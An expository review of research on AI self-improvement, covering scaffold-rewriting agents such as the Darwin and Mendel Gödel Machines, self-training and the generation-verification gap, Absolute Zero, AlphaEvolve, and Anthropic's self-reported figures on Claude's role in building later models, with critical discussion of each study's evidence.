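| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
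| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the system still got about three-fifths of the full gain. The rest, 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, came from letting improved agents make the changes, so earlier gains did lead to further ones. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with little variation, so its lead there was probably not luck. The reduced versions (ablations) appear to have been run only once each.

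The agents also became less likely to break themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the changes. Over 80 rounds, this meant about 41 working agents instead of 26. So *p*, the chance that a proposal helps in the model of proposer and evaluator, had probably risen.

But this improvement may have been largely a single step. An agent that has to replace a whole file to change one line will often damage the rest of the file. A better editing tool makes every later change safer, but the agent gets that benefit only once. The ablation shows that improved agents are better at making modifications, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

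It also tests only half of the proposer's work, because in both versions o1 decided what to change and the agents only made the changes. The agents could get better at programming but not at working out why they had failed.

### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, lets the system change this step too. A "hyperagent" is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, which has access to all earlier agents and their results, rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself.

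Later research sought a method that would work outside coding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself, because both are programming. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains thus depended on practising the same skill it needed to improve itself, much as AlphaGo Zero's gains depended on playing against itself.

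Hyperagents improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, two tasks on which earlier self-improving systems struggled unless people adapted them. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, they gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them for coding. The meta agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

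The researchers then had hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. These hyperagents were much better at producing such agents than the starting version was, and nearly all of the advantage came from the meta agent. This is stronger evidence than a rising score that the hyperagents had become better at improving agents, because skills specific to the old tasks were unlikely to help much with the new one.

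Without self-improvement, the Darwin Gödel Machine still made most of its gain, but the hyperagent experiments made little or no progress. One likely reason is that people had given the Darwin Gödel Machine a good diagnostic procedure, while the hyperagents started with a very simple meta agent and had to develop their own procedure.

Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the base models and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parent agents.

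### What the archive contributes

Removing the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine lowered performance more than keeping the modifier fixed. The SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%, and the Polyglot score did not rise. Without an archive, each new agent replaced its parent as long as it could still edit code, so a bad change handicapped every agent after it. STOP faced the same danger with weaker models. The archive limits the harm from a bad change because the system can always return to an earlier agent.

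That version neither compared scores nor kept old agents, so the version that always chose the best scorer is a better test of whether weak agents are worth keeping. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, and a system that followed only the best score would probably have abandoned that line.

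An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this problem. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the machine chooses what to modify by pooling an agent's results with those of all its descendants and using the combined record to estimate how promising that branch is.

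Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 50, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 35 of 50. Combined, A's branch solves 26 of 60 and B's solves 40 of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, although A itself scored higher. It draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates for each branch, so branches with few results still have a chance of being chosen.

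This separates skill at a task from skill at improvement, as the parity scores in STOP also did. A self-improving system needs an evaluator that can identify agents whose descendants will perform well, and a test of current performance does not do this well. Here, people rather than the agents redesigned the evaluator to make it better.

### Giving the modifier better evidence

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing agents but changes what information the modifier gets. Earlier systems usually gave the modifier one failure at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes gives it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, so that it can look for a weakness they share. At other times, the modifier gets two agents' attempts at the same task, preferably one failure and one success.

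They use a simplified calculation to explain why this should help. Suppose that a scaffold has 100 features and that each task depends on five of them. An agent with one faulty feature fails a task. The modifier knows only that one of five features is to blame, so it has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. If the same fault causes a second failure, it must be among the features that both tasks use. Apart from the faulty one, the tasks share on average

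(5 − 1)²/(100 − 1) ≈ 0.16

features. The modifier now has about 1.16 suspects instead of five, and its chance of picking correctly rises from 20% to at least 86%. This works only if the two failures really have the same cause and the modifier can recognise it.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. Both systems began with the same agent and had 200 task attempts and 24 modifications.

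| | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, sample | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The best Mendel agent scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so its result on the sample was not just luck. The sample score was 74.6% without comparisons between agents and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. The SWE-bench result is weaker evidence because the two systems differ by only three of 60 tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

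In one example, a skill passed between branches. An agent learned to treat a task's tests as an exact specification, including names and error messages, and then solved an exercise about chess queens that its ancestors had failed. An agent in another branch, which was still failing the exercise, saw the successful attempt, modified itself, and produced a descendant that solved the exercise.

A habit like this may also help on tasks that don't resemble Polyglot's exercises. The Polyglot agent solved six more of 60 tasks than the starting agent did on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and eight more of 60 on a version of SWE-bench in other programming languages. The agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two fewer than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and one more on the version in other languages.

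Both systems used the same base model, and their modifications had a similar average cost. The Mendel system therefore got better proposals just by arranging the evidence differently. How much intelligence is "available", in Yudkowsky's phrase, depends partly on the information a system has about its own failures.

### Which base model improves itself best

Self-modification here means editing code, so a large model trained specially for coding might do best. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B-A3B, a coding model with 80 billion parameters, compared with 35 billion for the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

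| | Coding model, 80 billion | General model, 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| After the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 40.0% | 73.3% |
| After the Mendel Gödel Machine | 41.7% | 78.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2025) | 70.2% | 90.7% |

The researchers concluded that neither size nor specialisation in coding is enough to predict self-improvement. They argued that a modifier must first diagnose why the agent failed, then find a change that would prevent similar failures. A model that writes code well but diagnoses badly will make valid edits to the wrong part of the scaffold. The general model did better on reasoning tests, which they took as a sign that it was also better at diagnosis.

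The figures support this explanation less well than they seem to. With the Mendel system, the general model solved six more tasks and the coding model five more, a difference of one task in 60. With the Huxley system, the coding model gained more, four tasks to the general model's three. The paper's tables give the general model's final score as 78.3%, but one passage gives it as 61.7%, which would be a decline.

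The general model looks better when improvement is measured as a share of the tasks each model initially failed. It started with 19 unsolved tasks and cut that number by six, or 32%. The coding model started with 40 and cut that number by five, or about 13%. But neither measure is clearly right, because the tasks a strong agent still fails may be unusually hard, while a weak agent may have easy gains left.

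The comparison also does not separate skill at diagnosis from skill at coding. The general model started with twice the coding model's score on SWE-bench and led by 21 points on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, so it may have produced the better final agent simply because it was better at programming. The models also differ less in size than their names suggest, because the "A3B" in both names means that each uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time.

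A direct test of Liu and colleagues' explanation would keep the same model editing the code and vary the model that diagnoses failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine already separates the two jobs, and it uses o1 for diagnosis because o1 reasoned better than the other models available. If the gains from self-modification grew with the diagnosing model's ability, the explanation would be much stronger.

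### Whether diagnosis requires general intelligence

If compounding gains depend on skill at diagnosing failures, then whether they require general intelligence depends on how broad that skill is. This skill resembles the rudimentary self-understanding that Minsky asked for. A modifier has to follow what an agent tried, notice where it went wrong, and tell a flaw in the scaffold from a difficulty specific to one task. It also has to predict how the base model will respond to a new tool or instruction.

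This is arguably a narrow skill. The logs, code and scores of coding agents are fairly regular in form, and each modification produces a result that a model could learn from. Someone could collect many thousands of failures, along with the changes that fixed them, and train a model on this task alone. Many of the changes described here, such as a better editing tool or a record of past attempts, require only the third of Yudkowsky's four steps in understanding code, and no theory of what intelligence is.

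However, an agent can fail because of anything its tasks involve. A coding agent may misread a request in ordinary English or misunderstand the accounting rules a program should follow. A specialist that knew only about scaffolds might see that the agent had gone wrong without understanding why. The meta agents in *Hyperagents* also applied what they had learned from paper review and robotics to grading mathematics, so at least some of their skill is not tied to one subject.

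Like STOP, these experiments cannot show whether an AI must already be intelligent before it can gain from modifying itself, because every base model had general abilities before self-modification began. Even the specialised coding model answered about three-quarters of the graduate-level science questions correctly.

### The argument for a ceiling

All these systems leave the base model's parameters fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such a system must eventually stop improving, at a limit set by the model.

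Their argument begins with a score that has a maximum. If the score starts at *V*<sub>0</sub> and cannot exceed *B*, and each round *t* raises it by *η*<sub>*t*</sub>, then

*η*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub> + *η*<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ *B* − *V*<sub>0</sub>.

If the score starts at 0.5 and its limit is 0.9, for instance, at most 40 rounds can each raise it by 0.01. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero as long as *B* stays fixed.

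*B* is the best result the model can reach by revising its work with a fixed scaffold. The authors assume that a new scaffold can raise this limit even if the model stays the same. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, so it can check changes that it couldn't check before. They also assume that a model with parameters *W* has a final limit, *V*\*(*W*), that it cannot exceed with any scaffold it can build. Rewriting the scaffold can then bring the system closer to *V*\*(*W*), but only changing the model can take it past that limit.

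Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved neither assumption. The assumption of a final limit is either nearly trivial or very strong. Any score that stops at 100% has some best value over all the scaffolds a model could build, so a limit exists by definition, and a system that retrained its model would also have to stop at 100%. The argument is informative about frozen models only if their limit is well below 100%, and it includes no way to calculate that limit.

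Their own experiments tested agents that revise their work inside a fixed scaffold. Two Claude models each had up to four rounds to fix 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. After the first round, the stronger model's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But an agent stopped once it had solved a problem, so the problems left for later rounds were fewer and harder. In 401 sessions of real programming with AI, the amount of code changed also fell as a session went on. The decline was similar in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, so the model being frozen is not necessarily the cause.

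The researchers also asked whether using more agents could overcome the limit. Picking the best of several agents' answers cannot exceed the best agent's limit. A majority vote can, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When the researchers compared 30 runs of the two Claude models under different conditions, most runs failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and every round had at least one problem that all 30 failed. Hall had argued that a community of AIs could escape the bias of any single member. These results suggest that copies of closely related models are too similar to gain much from this, although the Mendel system did find useful differences between agents that shared one model.

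### How the ceiling compares with the gains

Both research teams tested their evolved scaffolds with a different base model. If a scaffold still works after the change, the gain comes from the scaffold, but if its score then depends on the new model, the model limits what the scaffold can do.

| Benchmark | Base model during the search | Base model tested afterwards | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
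|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

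The first four rows come from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the last two from the Mendel Gödel Machine. The evolved scaffold did better in every row, though barely on Polyglot with the Claude models. The Mendel system's evolved Polyglot scaffold also scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 93.3% with the model used to evolve it.

Some of this fits the ceiling argument well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 20.0% and 19.0% on SWE-bench with the starting scaffold, and 50.0% and 59.5% with the evolved one. The poor scaffold had limited both models, and the newer model's advantage appeared only when the scaffold improved. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), in which a model designed its own improvement process as it worked. This worked better than fixed procedures for a strong model but worse for a medium one. As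 in STOP, the freedom to change more helped only the stronger model.

But nobody has found where any model's limit lies. The Huxley system brought Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 77.9% on Polyglot, while the Mendel system reached 93.2% with the same model and budget. Progress can therefore stop because the search is poor, well before the model reaches its limit. At 93%, the benchmark leaves little room for further gains. The Claude models may have gained so little on Polyglot because the scaffold corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini, not because they were near their limit.

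The large gains also do not fully establish the other assumption, that a new scaffold extends what a frozen model can do. An agent that makes several attempts and keeps the best may only be more reliable at finding solutions that the old agent would have found with enough tries. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could test this, but they have not run it. It would give one model four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Researchers would count how many tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts with each scaffold. If the count stayed the same, the scaffolds would only be making the search more efficient.

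The ceiling may also be much higher than a frozen model suggests, because a scaffold can contain any program. People wrote AlphaGo Zero's learning program without being able to play Go at the level it reached. A language model that wrote a similar program into its scaffold would have a superhuman Go player as a tool, although its own parameters had not changed. It might also write a program that trains a better language model. If that counts as a change of model, the ceiling applies only to scaffolds that never train anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes that agents eventually rewrite their own training code, but leaves this for later because training a model takes so much computation.

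## Language models trained on their own output

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrote the scaffold around a language model without changing the model's parameters. A model can also change its parameters by training on answers that it has written and judged itself. Ren and colleagues describe this kind of change as slower and harder to undo than rewriting a scaffold, but more lasting. Researchers have tried this training with models of many sizes, so the results give some idea of how capable a model must be before it can learn from its own judgment.

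### One round of self-training

A round starts with a set of questions and no answers. The model writes several answers to each question, with some randomness so that they differ. It then judges each answer in response to a new prompt, for example by giving a mark out of ten. A program keeps the answers with good marks and trains the model to produce similar answers more often. The retrained model can then begin another round.

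The same language model produces answers and judges them, and training changes how it does both. If a model that answers better also judges better, each round of training could make the next one more productive. This would be strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, although people still choose the questions and write the training procedure.

A model can learn from its own answers because they vary. If it solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, it can learn from those attempts to solve it every time, provided that it can identify which ones succeeded.

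### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the generation-verification gap as a measure of how much a model can gain this way. It is the accuracy of the answers the judge keeps minus the average accuracy of all the answers.

Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the judge keeps, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The gap is then

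*ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*)/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The gap is positive only if *h* is larger than *f*. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct.

| What the judge keeps | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones | 32 | 24 | 57% | +17 points |
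| 60% of both | 24 | 36 | 40% | 0 |
| 40% of correct answers, 50% of wrong ones | 16 | 30 | 35% | −5 points |

The middle row shows a model that is no better at judging answers than at producing them. If it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then approve it. Its judgment adds no information, so the answers it keeps are no better than the rest, and training on them teaches it nothing. To improve, a model has to recognize mistakes when judging its answers that it could not avoid when producing them.

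A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question.

### How the gap varies with model and task

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. These are the results for four Qwen-2 models on school mathematics problems, when the program kept only answers the model had marked at least eight out of ten.

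| Parameters | Accuracy before selection | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers suspect that each tenfold increase in computation adds a roughly constant amount, which differs between model families. But the absolute gap showed no such trend, and the pattern depended on how the model judged answers. When models could only label answers "correct" or "incorrect", one 7-billion-parameter model had a gap of 7.4 points, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family kept answers that were 5.6 points worse than its average.

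Song and colleagues also concluded that small models cannot improve themselves. They said three such models had zero or negative gaps with nearly every method. But in their figures, two of the three had positive gaps with seven of the eight methods, though most of these were below one point.

In another test, one model gave answers and another judged them. The gap widened when the judge was stronger and narrowed when the answerer was stronger, because a stronger answerer's mistakes were harder to spot. A model that improves at answering therefore also has to improve at judging, or its gap will shrink.

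Trivia questions produced almost no gap at any model size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and selection raised that by less than a third of a percentage point. Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it.

On small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the answers it kept were right. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, although it had gained on school mathematics. Song and colleagues guess that most models' pre-training data included plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku. Even when checking is easier than solving in principle, a model must be able to check answers in order to benefit.

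### A small model that spoiled its own answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a June 2026 study led by Google researchers, retrained the company's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and measured the results. These models are tiny compared with today's leading systems.

The models solved puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves." A knight could not say this, so Anna is a knave. Her statement is false, so Ben is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible solutions, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

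In the simpler method, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. An answer counted as good if at least 60% of the judgments approved it and as bad if at least 60% rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest, and they also tried other cut-offs. Training then made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. In the second method, the judge explained what was wrong and the model revised its answer, for up to four rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained each model using the true answers instead of its own judgment.

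| Parameters | Before training | Own judgment, best cut-off | Own feedback and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model hardly improved with the best of four cut-offs and got worse with the other three. Revision did not help it either, because it introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. In 100 cases with the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct answers rose from 59 to 74.

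With feedback, the 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of its score with true answers. The researchers conclude that models of about this size and above make better use of feedback. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single model, and the 4-billion model gained more points in total. The 12-billion model had less to gain, since true answers added only about six points to its score.

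The researchers think the smallest model failed partly because it rejected too many correct answers. They gave each judge 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. The 4-billion model approved 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, and the 1-billion model approved 16 and 15. By the formula above, the gaps are about five points and two points. With so few answers, either gap could be due to chance, so this test alone does not explain why one model improved so much more than the other.

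### Why later rounds add little

The 4-billion model became a much better judge after one round. It approved 31 of the 50 correct answers and only 9 of the 50 wrong ones, which raised the gap from about 5 points to 27 and lowered *f* from 42% to 18%. Its gains still shrank with each round, although a change like this should make them compound. The first round added 9.7 points to the model's puzzle score, the second added 2.6, and the third added 0.8.

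One reason is that the researchers tested the judge on examples from the training puzzles, which had only two or three people. Most of the remaining failures were on larger puzzles. When the second round used puzzles with four or five people, the model reached 44.8% with its own judgment and 53.3% with true answers, so its judgment was still limiting its performance on harder puzzles.

The same limit appears on the hardest puzzles, which involve six to eight people. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.3% of them at first, 20.6% after the two rounds with its own judgment, and 29.8% when the second round used true answers instead. The 12-billion-parameter model improved only from 24.4% to 27.5% with feedback. Using true answers to the small training puzzles did no better, so the training puzzles may have limited this model more than the judge did.

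Training also did little to extend the range of puzzles the model could solve at all. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts before training, and 78.8% after three rounds. Training mostly made it more likely to give solutions it could already find. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports even smaller gains on ordinary mathematics, where many of the training questions had no answer that a program could check. The score on one standard test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

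Song and colleagues had found a similar pattern in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in the larger models. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from learning to write answers in the required format. In the 7-billion model, the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed also fell, because training made some wrong answers more common. That chance did not fall when the researchers used the true solutions to select answers.

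### Two models of the same size

Even with a perfect evaluator, some models learn much more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which both have about three billion parameters. The models played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 7 and 10 can reach 42 with (7 − 3) × 10 + 2. A program checked the answers, so the models learned from their own attempts without having to judge them.

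Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before this training began. Size alone did not produce these habits, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still rarely backtracked.

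To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of them written by the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen under the same Countdown training. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the reasoning left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers did not explain the improvement.

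The researchers then repeated the test with ordinary mathematical text instead of Countdown examples. Text rich in the habits brought Llama up to Qwen's level, but similar text with few of them did not. This is good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, though it comes from only one game and two models.

The training rewards successful attempts, so it can strengthen only behavior that already appears in some of them. If a model never backtracks, the training cannot reward backtracking. For this task, then, Llama lacked a fairly specific ability, which a small amount of extra training could supply. But the habits came from a stronger model, or from human-written text that a stronger model had rearranged, and Llama did not discover them itself.

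### Small models that improved

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, obtained clear gains with a model of only three billion parameters. Their system also writes its own questions, each about a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several examples.

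The model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program twice to get the output, rejecting the program if the two outputs differ. The model then tries to solve the problem, and the computer checks its answer by running code. The model also earns a reward of 1 − *s* for proposing a problem, where *s* is the share of its attempts that solve it. A problem it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. As the model improves, it has to propose harder problems to earn the same reward, much as AlphaGo Zero faced a stronger opponent as it learned.

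The researchers measured the results on separate programming and mathematics tests.

| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.0% | 19.2% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen Coder, 3 billion | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen Coder, 7 billion | 40.2% | 50.4% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen Coder, 14 billion | 40.1% | 53.3% | 13.2 points |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. Size still helped, as the 14-billion model gained more than the 7-billion one from almost the same starting score. The 3-billion model also seemed to level off on tasks like those it trained on, while the two larger models kept improving. Model family mattered too, since the 8-billion Llama model gained less than the 3-billion Qwen model.

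The most likely reason such a small model could improve is that a computer checked its answers by running code. This check almost never lets a wrong answer through, so the model doesn't need to be a good judge. Zhao and colleagues removed human questions and answers from the training but kept an outside evaluator, the Python programming language, which people had built long before.

### Agreement in place of judgment

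An outside check cannot explain every success with a small model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* credits three methods from 2025 with improving small models: R-Zero, INTUITOR and EMPO. INTUITOR rewards a model for being confident in its answer, without checking whether the answer is right.

Majority voting could improve a model even without a good judge of its answers. Suppose that a model answers seven questions correctly in 60% of its attempts and three others correctly in 40%, and that it gives the same wrong answer every time it gets a particular question wrong. Its average accuracy is 54%. If it trains until it always gives its most common answer to each question, it will get the first seven right every time and the last three wrong every time. Its accuracy rises to 70% without the model ever recognising a mistake.

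Training a model on the answers it gives most often works only where the right answer is already the most common one. If the wrong answers are scattered, a model that is right 30% of the time may still improve, but if most attempts make the same mistake, training will reinforce it. The gain also comes only once, because after training the model gives the same answer every time and another vote changes nothing.

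Voting among repeated judgments helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake. The June 2026 study tested this with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 60 knights and knaves problems. With one prompt, single judgments were right 72.8% of the time, and a majority of three was right 73.3% of the time. If the errors had been independent, with the same chance of error on every problem, the majority would have been right about 82% of the time. Discarding answers on which the judgments disagreed was more useful. The 4-billion-parameter model judged more accurately as the researchers required more agreement, but requiring too much left too few answers for training.

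### Whether there is a fixed threshold

Parameter count does not set the threshold. In the June 2026 study, a repeat of the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while using true answers raised it to 30.6%. This larger model got less than a sixth of the available gain from its own judgment, whereas the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had got more than three-fifths.

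The researchers suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its own judgment becomes useful. That fits the Gemma and Qwen results on knights and knaves but is not a general rule. The largest Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested had a large gap on Sudoku, where it solved fewer than 9% of the puzzles, and almost no gap on trivia, where it answered 41% of the questions correctly.

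The threshold is better understood as a pair of conditions that a model and its evaluator must meet on a particular task. The model must sometimes succeed, and the evaluator must favour its successes over its failures. Larger models tend to meet these conditions on more tasks, so the threshold can look like a fixed level of ability in a study that uses one kind of puzzle and one family of models.

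This supports the weakest version of the claim that an AI must already be intelligent to gain from modifying itself, but how much ability it needs depends heavily on how its outputs are judged. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model barely improved when it judged which of its own outputs to train on, but its score rose by more than half when the outputs were selected using the correct answers.

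## AI companies' use of AI to build AI

AI companies use their language models to write code, run experiments and speed up the training of later models. People still choose the goals, and they judge the results with help from automatic tests and the models. The models help build their successors but rarely change themselves. Each successor may then do more of the work on the model after it. This is by far the largest case of AI helping to improve AI, but most of the figures come from the companies, which have a commercial interest in making their models look capable.

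### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs much as AutoML-Zero did, but it uses a language model instead of random mutation to generate changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, since the model supplies variation and a scoring program selects among the results.

As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores any version of it. At each step, AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with its scores and several other good programs. The model proposes replacements for passages of the code. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, scores the new program and stores it for later steps to build on. It can run quick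 tests first and save the longer ones for promising programs.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel, a small program for a calculation that a chip repeats constantly. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the grids into smaller pieces. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also said that improving a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better method of scheduling tasks, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

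AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped to train the model it depends on when it made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster. But this feedback loop was weak, because the faster kernel cut total training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup reduces a kernel's running time by about 19%, so this kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, and even eliminating it would have saved only that 5%. A shorter training run also produces the same Gemini, unless Google uses the saving for more training. The next version of AlphaEvolve would therefore be hardly any better at finding improvements.

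The quality of the language model mattered to the search. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the paper, describes tests on two mathematical problems in which the researchers removed one part of the system at a time. Results got worse when they used only small language models, took the background information out of the prompts, or made the model start from the original program every time instead of building on its successes.

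FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. But it worked on single functions of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of proposals and a test that took no more than 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so each test can take far longer. Novikov and colleagues say it can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. A thousand such tests take 100,000 hours, while a million would take 100 million, or more than 11,000 years on one machine. A weak model can therefore be good enough when each test takes very little computing, but longer tests require a better model, which needs fewer proposals.

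### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public figures come from *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, and all of them are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, April–June 2026 |
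| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 52 times, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Better next step than a researcher who went off course | 51%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 64%, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |

Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers often overestimate how much AI helps them.

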